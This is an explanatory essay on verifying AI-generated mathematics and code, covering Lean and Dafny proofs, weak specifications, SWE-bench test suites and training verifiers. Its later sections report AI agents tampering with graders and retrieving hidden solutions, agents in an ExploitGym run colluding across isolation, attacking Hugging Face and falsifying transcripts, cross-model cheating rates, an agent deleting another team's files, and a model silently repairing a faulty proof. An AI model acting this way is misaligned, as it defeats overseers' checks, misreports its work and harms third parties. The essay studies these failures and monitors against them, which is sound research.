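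Karazoupis planted the error, so the experiment shows that such errors can pass but not how often they occur. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes an accidental one from Flyspeck, the project that formally proved Kepler's conjecture. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74 percent. Inside a ball of radius r the density can be a little higher, so the proof gave a bound of π/√18 + c/r. In 2017 a reader noticed that the constant c depended on the arrangement, whereas the intended statement needed one c for all of them. A careful team had missed this error, and no kernel could have caught it. It did little harm, since c/r still shrinks to zero for any single arrangement as r grows.

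Errors in AI-generated statements can be far more common. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想* (梦晨, 2026) mentions an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including false statements and theorems with no real content, all of which had passed the machine check. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that Meta's paper counted 56 percent of the target statements in one book as formalized, but that a Lean user who went through them could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had mostly used other AI models to check whether the translations were faithful.

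### The dispute over the Connes counterexample

In August 2026 mathematicians argued over whether something similar had happened to a research result. On 1 August OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs, including a counterexample to a conjecture that Alain Connes made around 1980. The conjecture concerns groups, which are collections of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians can build a *von Neumann algebra* from any group, and very different groups sometimes give the same algebra. Connes conjectured that this never happens when the groups meet two conditions.

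One condition is that the group is *ICC* (has infinite conjugacy classes), which means that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. The conjugates of an element g are the elements hgh⁻¹, where h is any element of the group. The other condition, Kazhdan's *property (T)*, restricts how the group can act on Hilbert spaces, which are like ordinary space but may have infinitely many dimensions.

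OpenAI's model constructed two different groups with the same algebra and proved, in about 37,000 lines of Lean, that both groups meet both conditions. A day later J. L. Nielsen published a critique which argued that one of the groups meets neither. As 梦晨 explains, Nielsen followed the chain of lemmas behind the ICC claim and objected that they deal with a transformed version of the group and not with the original, which has central elements. A central element commutes with everything, so hgh⁻¹ is always g, and its only conjugate is itself. A group with a central element other than the identity therefore cannot be ICC. Nielsen suggested three explanations for how Lean could have accepted the proof anyway:

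- OpenAI's definition of property (T) does not match Kazhdan's.
- The proof covers only part of the group but counts as a proof for all of it.
- The group in the code is not the one that OpenAI's written description presents.

Nielsen had not checked whether the second group is ICC and acknowledged that the code might prove it. theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the critique's abstract on Mastodon in September. According to the abstract, Nielsen had also formalized both objections in Lean without errors, and "The conjecture remains open."

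Each side had a Lean proof. Unless a kernel is unsound, the two proofs cannot contradict each other about the same group under the same definitions, so they must differ in the group or the definitions. Kallel and El Louadi, who took no side on the mathematics, found that OpenAI's formal statement includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way. They placed the dispute in the category that takes the most work to audit, because a reader cannot tell from the statement whether the lemmas apply to the group that OpenAI actually used.

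That seems too pessimistic. A kernel checks whether a lemma applies to the object it is used on, so it would have rejected the error in Nielsen's second explanation. The third explanation would make OpenAI's description wrong, but the conjecture would still be false, because any two groups with the right properties refute it. The proof would fail to refute the conjecture only if the definitions contained an error, as in the first explanation.

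Kallel and El Louadi did find a point in the definition of property (T) that needs expert review. Lean sorts types by size into levels called universes, and OpenAI's definition considers only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group. A definition that ignores some spaces could be too easy to satisfy. For a countable group this should be harmless, because if the group violates property (T) on a huge Hilbert space, it also does so on a smaller one that the definition covers. But a kernel check would never have revealed the issue, and settling it takes a specialist.

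A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted the critique, and commentators pointed out an apparent error in its group theory. Others questioned where the critique had come from and whether a machine had written it. Some people asked language models which side was right. As of 28 August, Kallel and El Louadi knew of no qualified specialist who had read the 223-line formal statement and reported what it means, and none seems to have done so since.

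By then, however, the case against the conjecture no longer depended on OpenAI's construction. *ICC property (T) groups without W$^*$-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) gave a separate counterexample, and *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formal mathematics, lists a formalization of it that takes some results as given. Kallel and El Louadi counted at least three independent machine-generated counterexamples from different laboratories. The original conjecture is false, which surprised specialists less than it might have because they had long thought it too broad. According to Zhou, they had already turned to a narrower version about a family of groups called higher-rank lattices. MathWorld now cites OpenAI's groups as the answer to a further question, whether only finitely many groups of this kind can share an algebra, because OpenAI found infinitely many that do.

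### How much an expert has to read

Someone could have settled the dispute without reading 37,000 lines, because OpenAI had put the statements of its ten results in separate files, without the proofs. Kallel and El Louadi measured the proofs at 20.6 megabytes and the statements at 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. They estimated that the right person could read the 223-line Connes statement in an afternoon.

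The difficulty lies in the definitions those lines contain. Alpöge's Riemann theorem relied on Mathlib's vetted definitions. OpenAI's statement files also import Mathlib, but they add 218 definitions of their own to support 38 theorem statements. The statement about multicolour Ramsey numbers, a graph colouring problem, needed only three, while the Connes statement had 22, including definitions of property (T) and the von Neumann algebra itself. A result on the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, had 40. It claims that a problem is NP-hard, which roughly means at least as hard as everything in NP, but it uses its own definitions of NP and of Turing machines, the idealized computers on which the definition of NP rests. If either definition is wrong, the theorem doesn't prove that the problem is NP-hard in the usual sense.

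So the reader has to know both the research field and Lean, and few people do. OpenAI reported that it had spent less than $2,000 on computing for each problem. Its records described the release as "agent-reviewed", which means that AI agents had done the review. By contrast, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane earlier, in May 2026, five mathematicians published a version of the argument on the same day. They had checked and simplified it themselves, and the meaning of the theorem was not in doubt.

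Kallel and El Louadi argue that no tool can ever take over this last step. To check mechanically that a formal statement matches an informal question, a program would need a formal version of the question, and then somebody would have to check that version. The final comparison therefore cannot be a proof, but it may not require a person, since a language model can also read a statement and judge what it means. However, a model's judgement isn't guaranteed to be sound, as Meta's textbooks showed.

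Kallel and El Louadi recommend that authors use library definitions wherever these exist, which makes the reader's job easier. They also want journals to require a named expert to certify that the formal statement matches the intended question.

### The two proofs of Navier–Stokes blow-up

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved that solutions to these equations can "blow up", meaning the fluid's speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness", which is fair for the Lean proof. But OpenAI had also published a written proof for people to read, and Bastounis and colleagues showed that the two proofs differ.

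They began with a much simpler example. The polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a wrong proof of this fact and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. The model returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, but that did not show whether the original argument was correct. If a model's goal is to produce code that Lean accepts, repairing a faulty proof without mentioning it serves that goal.

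In the Navier–Stokes proof they documented two mismatches. One is in an estimate for a function φ that solves an equation with a given function F on one side. If ‖F‖ₘ measures the size of F and its first m derivatives, the two versions are

- written proof: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean proof: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where C and K are constants that do not depend on F. The Lean version is weaker because it needs control of one more derivative of F. Both proofs add up infinitely many terms, and the Lean proof makes those terms shrink faster than they need to, which uses up the extra derivative. The other mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure. The written proof bounds it using only the size of a velocity field, but the Lean proof also uses the field's rate of change and reaches its bound by a different argument.

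Neither mismatch undermines the Lean proof. F is smooth, so it has derivatives of every order, and the kernel has checked that the later steps work with the estimates they use. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct. They say that Lean has not checked the written proof, but they do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

Second, Bastounis and colleagues claim that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients and, for one of them, defines n as the smallest natural number for which the polynomial has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if such an n exists. They prove that no program can decide whether such an n exists for every polynomial on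 such a list, even with a device that solves the halting problem.

Lean will not detect the problem. For example, the equation x + y − n = 0 has the solution x = n, y = 0 for every n, so there is no smallest n without a solution, and r is undefined. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity. The same kind of convention made 6 − 20 equal to 0 in the Goldbach example.

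The mismatches concern the written proof and have no bearing on whether the theorem is true. The impossibility result could in principle, because the final statement is also a translation, and if it were mistranslated, the kernel would have certified a different theorem. But like the undecidability of the halting problem, the result rules out only a single method that works for every text. A mathematician can still read one statement about fluids and decide whether it is translated correctly. Only that check matters for the truth of the theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues did not find fault with the statement.

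People who rely on claims in a paper that Lean didn't check have more reason to worry. In October OpenAI released a counterexample to an algebra conjecture by Irving Kaplansky. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the group in the counterexample would also be non-sofic, roughly meaning that finite permutations cannot approximate it, but the Lean statement omits this claim. In early December OpenAI posted six papers on four-dimensional spheres. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean had accepted one counterexample to a famous conjecture, while the papers also claim that infinitely many exist.

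A simple remedy is to publish a list of the differences between the paper's statements and the formal ones. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) has a table that matches its theorems with their Lean versions and notes where they differ. For instance, one formal definition requires every point in a graph to have at least seven connections, while the paper requires only five. Readers of the table can see that this difference is harmless, since every point in the paper's random graphs has more than seven.

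### Verified programs with nothing to verify

Specifications for programs are often weaker still. Engineers who check hardware and software designs call the extreme case *vacuity*. For example, the rule "whenever the alarm sounds, the valve closes" holds in any design where the alarm never sounds. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the first efficient method for detecting vacuity to 2001 and notes that commercial checking tools now routinely look for it.

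In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) looked for a related problem in AI-written code. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer can add a *postcondition*, a statement of what must be true of the code's result, and Dafny tries to prove that the code always satisfies it. Without a postcondition, Dafny still proves some things, such as that the program terminates, but not that it gives the right answer.

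A model asked to write a Dafny program that returns the largest number in a list might write a good specification of "largest" but never refer to it in the program, so Dafny would have nothing to compare the result with. Or the program might refer to a specification that only requires the result to be zero or more. Dafny would then accept a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an existing method for generating Python programs by way of Dafny, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the model and ten attempts at each problem. They recorded how many programs Dafny accepted, how many of the accepted ones had any postcondition, and how many had one that mentioned the separate specification. They also ran ordinary tests:

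| Benchmark | Attempts | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs with one tied to the specification | Attempts that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% | 92.6% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% | 63.4% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% | 55.2% |

On the last benchmark, Dafny accepted 92 percent of the attempts, but only 55 percent passed the tests. Much of this gap comes from the example in the prompt, which had no postcondition and listed expected results. Dafny assumes these results hold during verification and checks them only when the program runs. The model copied that pattern. Dafny and the method both worked as designed, but a verification rate of 99.1 percent does not mean that 99.1 percent of the programs are correct.

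The 1.9 percent figure is also an imperfect measure of how many programs had a meaningful postcondition. It leaves out meaningful postconditions that don't mention a separate specification, such as "the result is twice the input", and it would include any program that refers to a specification that is always true. The 94.7 percent of accepted HumanEval programs with no postcondition at all are stronger evidence, because for those Dafny had no general statement about the answer to prove.

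A second experiment tested whether requiring the link is enough. Vempaty and colleagues' own system rejects any component whose postconditions do not mention the specification. They used it to write programs in Rust, then ran hidden tests on the programs in which every component had passed the system's checks. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 programs failed (11.5 percent), and on another, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.8 percent). Weak specifications are the obvious explanation, but errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could also have caused some of the failures.

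A more direct method is to test whether the specification accepts known correct outputs and rejects known wrong ones. On the second benchmark, the researchers applied four checks, including this one, to the 1,316 programs that had passed both Dafny and the hidden tests, and only 535 passed all four. So a program can pass every test even though its specification would also have allowed a wrong program. In the Goldbach example, this kind of test takes seconds, since anyone can see that 3 and 3 are a wrong answer for 20 and that the statement accepts them.

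### The objection from 1979

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis warned in 1979 against relying on verified programs. They argued that people trust a theorem because mathematicians have read the proof, doubted it, simplified it, taught it and used it. They thought machine-checked proofs of programs were too long and tedious for anyone to do this, so such proofs could never earn the same trust.

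*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) renewed the argument after OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them for errors in less than a day. DeMillo and Lipton object that nobody has checked the definitions, that the checker is itself fallible software, and that an unreadable proof teaches nothing. They challenge AI companies to pick one theorem and send someone to a mathematics conference to explain it and answer questions from the audience.

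Their case about definitions rests on Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. If V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, then

V − E + F = 2

The formula corners − edges + faces = 2 holds for a cube, which has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces. But the result is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow space inside. Mathematicians needed another hundred years of counterexamples to work out which solids the formula covers. DeMillo and Lipton conclude that formal definitions of interesting problems will never be finished, and they predict that formal provers "will always report *FAILED*" on such theorems.

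That prediction had already failed. Anthropic had published its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and the Riemann proof followed in November. Euler's case also supports formal proof in one respect. His formula is false for solids shaped like picture frames, so a kernel would not have accepted a proof of it for all solids, and Euler would have had to state which solids he meant.

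The usual reply to the rest of the argument is that people only have to read the statement, which is far shorter than the proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were right that acceptance is a social process but wrong about what people would end up discussing. Mathematicians now argue about whether the formal statement is the right one. For the Riemann hypothesis, they would only have to discuss one line and the definitions behind it, however long the proof was.

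This reply is a good one on whether the theorem is true, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to understand why the theorem holds. The reply also depends on who wrote the specification. An old definition in Mathlib is no harder to read when the generator is stronger, but if the generator also writes the definitions, as OpenAI's model did for the Connes counterexample, a more capable one can produce more definitions, and subtler ones, for the same few experts to judge. The safest arrangement is for people to settle the statement before the generator starts work.

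Writing the correct formal statement is much easier in mathematics than in software. The Riemann hypothesis has not changed since 1859, but the requirements for a payment system change every few months and would fill many pages if written formally. Few companies write them that way, and most rely on tests instead.

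## Test suites as the check on coding agents

A test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the answer that the test's author expects. Tests are far easier to write than a formal specification, and a computer can run thousands of them in minutes, but each one covers a single case. Here is a Python function that should return True for leap years and False for all others:

```
def is_leap(year):
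    return year % 4 == 0
```

The expression `year % 4` is the remainder after dividing by 4, so the function returns True whenever 4 divides the year. It passes these three tests:

- 2024 should give True
- 2023 should give False
- 2000 should give True

On a fourth input, 1900, it wrongly returns True. Years ending in 00 are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, as 2000 is, so 1900 was not a leap year.

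Programmers often measure coverage by the share of a program's lines that the tests run. These three tests run every line, so their coverage is 100 percent, but the mistake is a missing rule, which line coverage cannot detect. The function is right for every year from 1901 to 2099 and wrong for only three years in each 400-year cycle of the calendar. Somebody who knows the rule can expose the error with one test, but a hundred tests on years picked at random from one cycle would miss it 47 percent of the time.

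A generator that has the test inputs can pass the tests without implementing a general rule. For example, a function that returns True for 2024 and 2000 and False for every other year also passes all three tests.

### From a repository to a reward

Many coding tasks for AI agents come from the history of open-source software. On GitHub, where developers store much of it, someone who wants to change a project submits a pull request (PR). The project's maintainers review the change and decide whether to merge it. Many pull requests respond to an issue, which is a report of a bug or a request for a feature, and many include new tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba published in June, describes a pipeline that turns pull requests into tasks:

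1. The pipeline takes a merged pull request with a linked issue and separates the fix from the tests.
2. It restores the project to its state before the fix, in an isolated environment that contains all the software the project needs.
3. It writes a script that runs the tests and returns a pass or a fail.
4. It tries the script on the old code, which must fail, and on the code with the fix, which must pass. If either result is wrong, an AI agent repairs the script.

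The agent under evaluation receives the issue and the old code and writes its own patch to fix the problem. SWE-bench, the best-known family of benchmarks of this kind, grades the patch with two sets of tests, according to the research organization Epoch AI. Fail-to-Pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Pass-to-Pass tests already passed on the old code and show whether the patch has broken something else. In reinforcement learning, the test result also serves as the reward. The model attempts the tasks repeatedly, and training makes whatever led to a pass more likely.

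Step 4 shows that the tests can distinguish the old code from one particular fix. The agent will write a different program, and nothing in the pipeline shows that the tests can distinguish good programs from bad ones.

### Wrong patches that pass, and right ones that fail

In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had screened for unfair tests. By early 2026 the best agent passed 78.80 percent of them. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) then strengthened the tests for half of the tasks, adding some that target code the old tests never ran and others that catch plausible but wrong patches generated for this purpose. The stronger tests rejected 19.78 percent of the previously passing patches from 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell to 62.20 percent, and it dropped to fifth place.

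These figures give a rough false-accept rate. Out of every 100 tasks, the top agent failed 21.2 under the old tests and passed another 16.6 with patches that the new tests rejected. If all 37.8 of those patches are wrong, the old tests accepted 44 percent of the agent's wrong patches. The share of accepted patches that were wrong is lower, at 21 percent, because the agent was usually right.

It is often hard to establish whether a patch that passes its tests is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews PatchDiff, an audit of 877 patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The auditors first ran all the tests that the projects' developers had written, including those the benchmark leaves out, and found 68 patches that failed. They also generated inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the original fix. This flagged 260 patches as suspicious,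 215 of which the developers' tests had not caught. When people examined 77 of the suspicious patches, they judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. A patch can differ from the original fix on an input for which the specification doesn't define the correct behavior, and running more tests cannot settle such a case.

In another audit that the review covers, just correcting the program that reads the test log changed the verdicts on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified.

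Tests can also reject correct patches, for example by requiring an exact error message that the issue never mentions. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes how to confirm such cases by loosening the suspect test and rerunning the patches that failed it. The method needs a control group, because more patches will pass a looser test whether or not the original was unfair.

OpenAI stopped using its own benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, in February 2026, citing flawed tests and the leakage of tasks into training data (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but retracted the recommendation after auditing that benchmark. According to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review with AI agents found 200 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks broken, and a review by experienced engineers found 249. Some tests enforced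 details that the instructions left out, and others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. The best models' pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Even if only 200 tasks were broken, a model with that score must have passed at least 56 of them.

### What maintainers would merge

Before these pull requests became tasks, maintainers decided whether each fix was good enough. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 patches by five models. METR did not tell them where each patch came from, and it mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of those, so METR treated 68 percent as a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance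 rate was on average 24 percentage points below their test score, and the maintainers would have turned down about half of the patches that passed the tests.

Some of these patches worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not check. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem, and better test coverage could have caught those. The tests rejected valid patches far less often than they passed unacceptable ones. Maintainers reviewed a sample of failed patches covering 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue.

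The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review, so METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR also found weak evidence that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. When it counted only models that had been the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points and was not statistically significant.

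A merge is not proof of quality either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 30 merged patches in which coding agents tried to make software faster. Nine brought no significant improvement or made things worse. Tests came with 28 of the patches, but for 17 of those the tests also passed on the old code, so they could not show an improvement. Rejections are also hard to interpret. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on a manual inspection of 717 agent pull requests, warns that some failed because of a project's workflow or for reasons nobody wrote down.

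One remedy is to have maintainers write down their standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which sells its own coding agent. More than 20 maintainers built the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. The agent must also write tests, and these must fail on the old code. Most of the tests in *Merged, Not Measured* would not have. If a patch differs from the reference solution only in superficial ways, such as the name of a function, a language model adapts the tests to fit. Before a task is used, its author tries to get a wrong solution accepted, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might.

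These standards were much harder for models to meet at first. In June the best model scored 13.4 percent on the 50 hardest tasks. A new version with larger tasks followed in October, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports scores of 45.5 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. By Cognition's own measurements, the original benchmark's false-accept rate was 81 percent lower than SWE-bench Pro's. But its 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours of expert work. That is feasible for a benchmark, but training a model requires far more tasks.

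### The Qwen team's three criteria

The Qwen team describes this tradeoff with three criteria for a verifier:

- *Scalability*: the verdicts are cheap enough to produce in the numbers that training needs.
- *Faithfulness*: the verdicts reflect what the user really wants.
- *Robustness*: the verdicts stay reliable on varied and adversarial inputs, and under pressure from a generator that keeps getting stronger.

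Faithfulness requires a correct specification and good coverage, and robustness includes independence of capability. The team argues that most verifiers meet only two of the criteria. Tests are cheap to run and fairly robust but cover only a small part of what people want. Language-model judges are cheap to run and can be faithful, but a generator can learn to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust but too slow.

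To make tests more faithful, the team screened the tasks before training with a judge, a language model that can explore the project, run commands and read the tests. It checks whether the instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests match it. Bad tasks included instructions only a few words long, references to private Slack conversations, and a test that required the program to reproduce a typo.

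The team compared the judge's verdicts with human labels. *Precision* is the share of the tasks the judge approved that people had also approved, and *recall* is the share of the tasks people approved that the judge approved too, which makes it the judge's true-accept rate. When the judge had worked examples and could see the original fix, the results were:

| Question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
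| Is the instruction clear? | 100% | 83.12% |
| Do the tests match the instruction? | 75.93% | 87.23% |

So about one in four of the tasks that the judge approved as well matched were not. Without the original fix, the judge's precision and recall on this question were both 78.72 percent. Showing it the fix raised recall and lowered precision, and gave the best combined score on the question. However, when there are plenty of tasks to choose from, precision arguably matters more than recall, since discarding a good task does little harm and training on a bad one rewards the wrong behaviour.

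Even this imperfect screening helped. A Qwen model trained on the screened tasks did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro than one trained on unscreened tasks, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. The team also found that bad tasks were much more common among those a model never solved, so a task that looks very hard may have tests that no reasonable solution would pass.

For some kinds of work, tests are not enough. Wei's example of something easy to check was a website, which a layperson can try out. When the Qwen team trained a model with judges given only a page's code and screenshots, the model learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. A judge given recordings of the page in use did not have this problem, because extra code that does nothing doesn't show up in a recording. In the recordings, a program clicked and scrolled through the page in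 a real browser, following actions that a model had planned.

The team also had an AI agent evaluate whole programs written from a description. Early versions of the evaluator often approved code without running it, and some repaired the generator's bugs before grading the result. After several rounds of better instructions, the evaluator picked the best of up to four programs 67 percent of the time, up from 58 percent at the start. Another round added more detailed rules, and the rate fell to 60 percent.

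The team then used an evaluator to select training data. A model trained on the selected data scored 23.52 on a benchmark, compared with 21.61 for one trained on a random sample of the same size. Training on all the data, about twice as much, gave 24.75, so selection helped but did not fully make up for having less data. The same model had also written and graded the programs, so it may have missed its own mistakes.

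### Monitoring how the agent got its answer

Tests check only the finished code, not how the agent produced it. An agent that finds the original fix online and copies it will pass. The code may be good, but the pass is no evidence that the agent can solve the problem, and rewarding such passes trains the model to look for answers. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this *solution contamination*. It is a failure of separation because the agent has obtained the verifier's hidden answers.

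The Qwen team had already closed some of these routes by removing later changes from each project's history and cutting off the network where a task did not need it. It then reviewed a model's attempts at the training tasks and found that 60 percent of the attempts passed. The agent had retrieved a solution in 4 percent of attempts, and 72 percent of those passed. It had tampered with the grading software in 8 percent, and only 41 percent of those passed. The team takes the lower figure as a sign that its precautions had made tampering less effective. That may be so, but agents might also tamper mostly on tasks they would otherwise fail, in which case tampering could still be raising their chances of passing.

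So the team added a monitor that examines the record of each attempt, including commands, network connections and opened files, and reduces the reward if the record matches any pattern on a list of suspicious ones. Periodically during training, an AI reviewer inspects recent attempts, and the team adds any new tricks to the list.

*The Verification Horizon* compares a model trained this way with one trained without the monitor. A pass counts as *hacked* if the attempt triggered the monitor and as *clean* if it did not. The total pass rate in the last column is the sum of the two:

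| Benchmark | Monitor in training | Hacked passes | Clean passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | no | 41.35% | 36.49% | 77.84% |
| | yes | 0.70% | 64.98% | 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | no | 23.76% | 50.73% | 74.49% |
| | yes | 0.84% | 66.33% | 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | no | 20.61% | 33.43% | 54.04% |
| | yes | 0.13% | 50.27% | 50.40% |
| Average | no | 28.57% | 40.22% | 68.79% |
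| | yes | 0.56% | 60.53% | 61.09% |

When the model was trained with the monitor, the hacked rate fell on average from 28.57 to 0.56 percent and the clean rate rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent, but the total pass rate fell by almost eight points. Anyone who looked only at the tests would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, even though more than 40 percent of its passes were hacked.

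The model trained against the same monitor that defines "clean", which weakens this result. A model can reduce its hacked rate by giving up shortcuts or by switching to shortcuts that the monitor doesn't recognize, and attempts that use unrecognized shortcuts would count as clean. The large rise in clean passes probably includes a lot of honest work, but finding out how much would require a separate check, such as having people read a sample of the clean attempts.

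### Does the verifier have to keep improving?

The Qwen team concludes much more broadly that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow" (the "policy" is the model in training), and that developers must therefore keep improving the verifier along with the generator.

Its run without a monitor directly supports this. Late in training, the pass rate stayed high while the clean rate dropped sharply. A pass became a worse sign of honest work as the model learned, even though the tests had not changed.

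The case for continual updates is weaker. The main text compares having no monitor with having one that the team kept updating, and it reports no run with a fixed monitor. A fixed monitor might have worked just as well, so the data show that monitoring helped but not that the updates were necessary. A controlled experiment on reward hacking would include a fixed-monitor run and grade every model with a checker that none of them had trained against.

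The team also cites Rice's theorem, which limits what can be decided about the behavior of arbitrary programs. But that limit applies equally to fixed and updated verifiers, and to programs written by weak and strong generators. The theorem explains why a verifier for arbitrary software will be imperfect, but it gives no reason to expect the verifier to get worse.

The conclusion is false if taken literally, because multiplication is a fixed verifier and will still catch every wrong factor of RSA-896. A narrower version is more plausible. If a fixed verifier checks only part of what people want, a generator under training can get better at that part while neglecting the rest. This applies to nearly every test suite for ordinary software, so the Qwen team's advice is sound in practice, even though its experiment doesn't establish it.

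### The attack on Hugging Face

A monitor also depends on separation, because it needs an accurate record of what the agent did. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and return a secret string, the flag, as proof. Hundreds of them ended up attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that these agents' main aim was to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, with stealing the answers a lesser aim.

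The trouble began with tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones given these tasks. An honest agent cannot pass an impossible task, so any pass on one is a false accept. Screening for broken tasks, as the Qwen team did, therefore guards against cheating as well as improving the data.

Several kinds of separation then failed. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so the verifier's answers were no longer hidden. The boundary around the evaluation also failed when about 700 agents joined the attack on another company's systems. A monitor like the Qwen team's would have had to rely on transcripts of the agents' work, and about 7 percent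 of those METR evaluated contained falsified passages, though METR found only small falsifications.

The agents could have passed without attacking anyone. They believed the scorer would check their transcripts to see whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way, and they were looking for a way around that check. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never implemented the check, and the scorer would have accepted the flags they already had, but their mistaken belief kept them from relying on those flags.

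METR's conclusions about motive are less certain than its account of which barriers failed. Its two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. But the number of agents that took part is enough to undermine the common security assumption that each agent faces the verifier alone. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task so that others could learn from the result, and together they reached goals that none could have reached alone. This means a barrier that stops one agent may not stop a thousand copies that share what they find.

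### How often different models cheat

A gap in separation does harm only if an agent uses it, and models differ greatly in how often they do. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) says that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary and meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, one agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using.

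The table combines rates from the tracker with others that appeared in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
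| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and more capable models do not cheat more in this comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 did far better than Grok 4.7 on FrontierCode 2.0 and cheated far less. A model's ability to exploit a weak verifier is separate from its tendency to do so, and developers seem to have a good deal of influence over that tendency.

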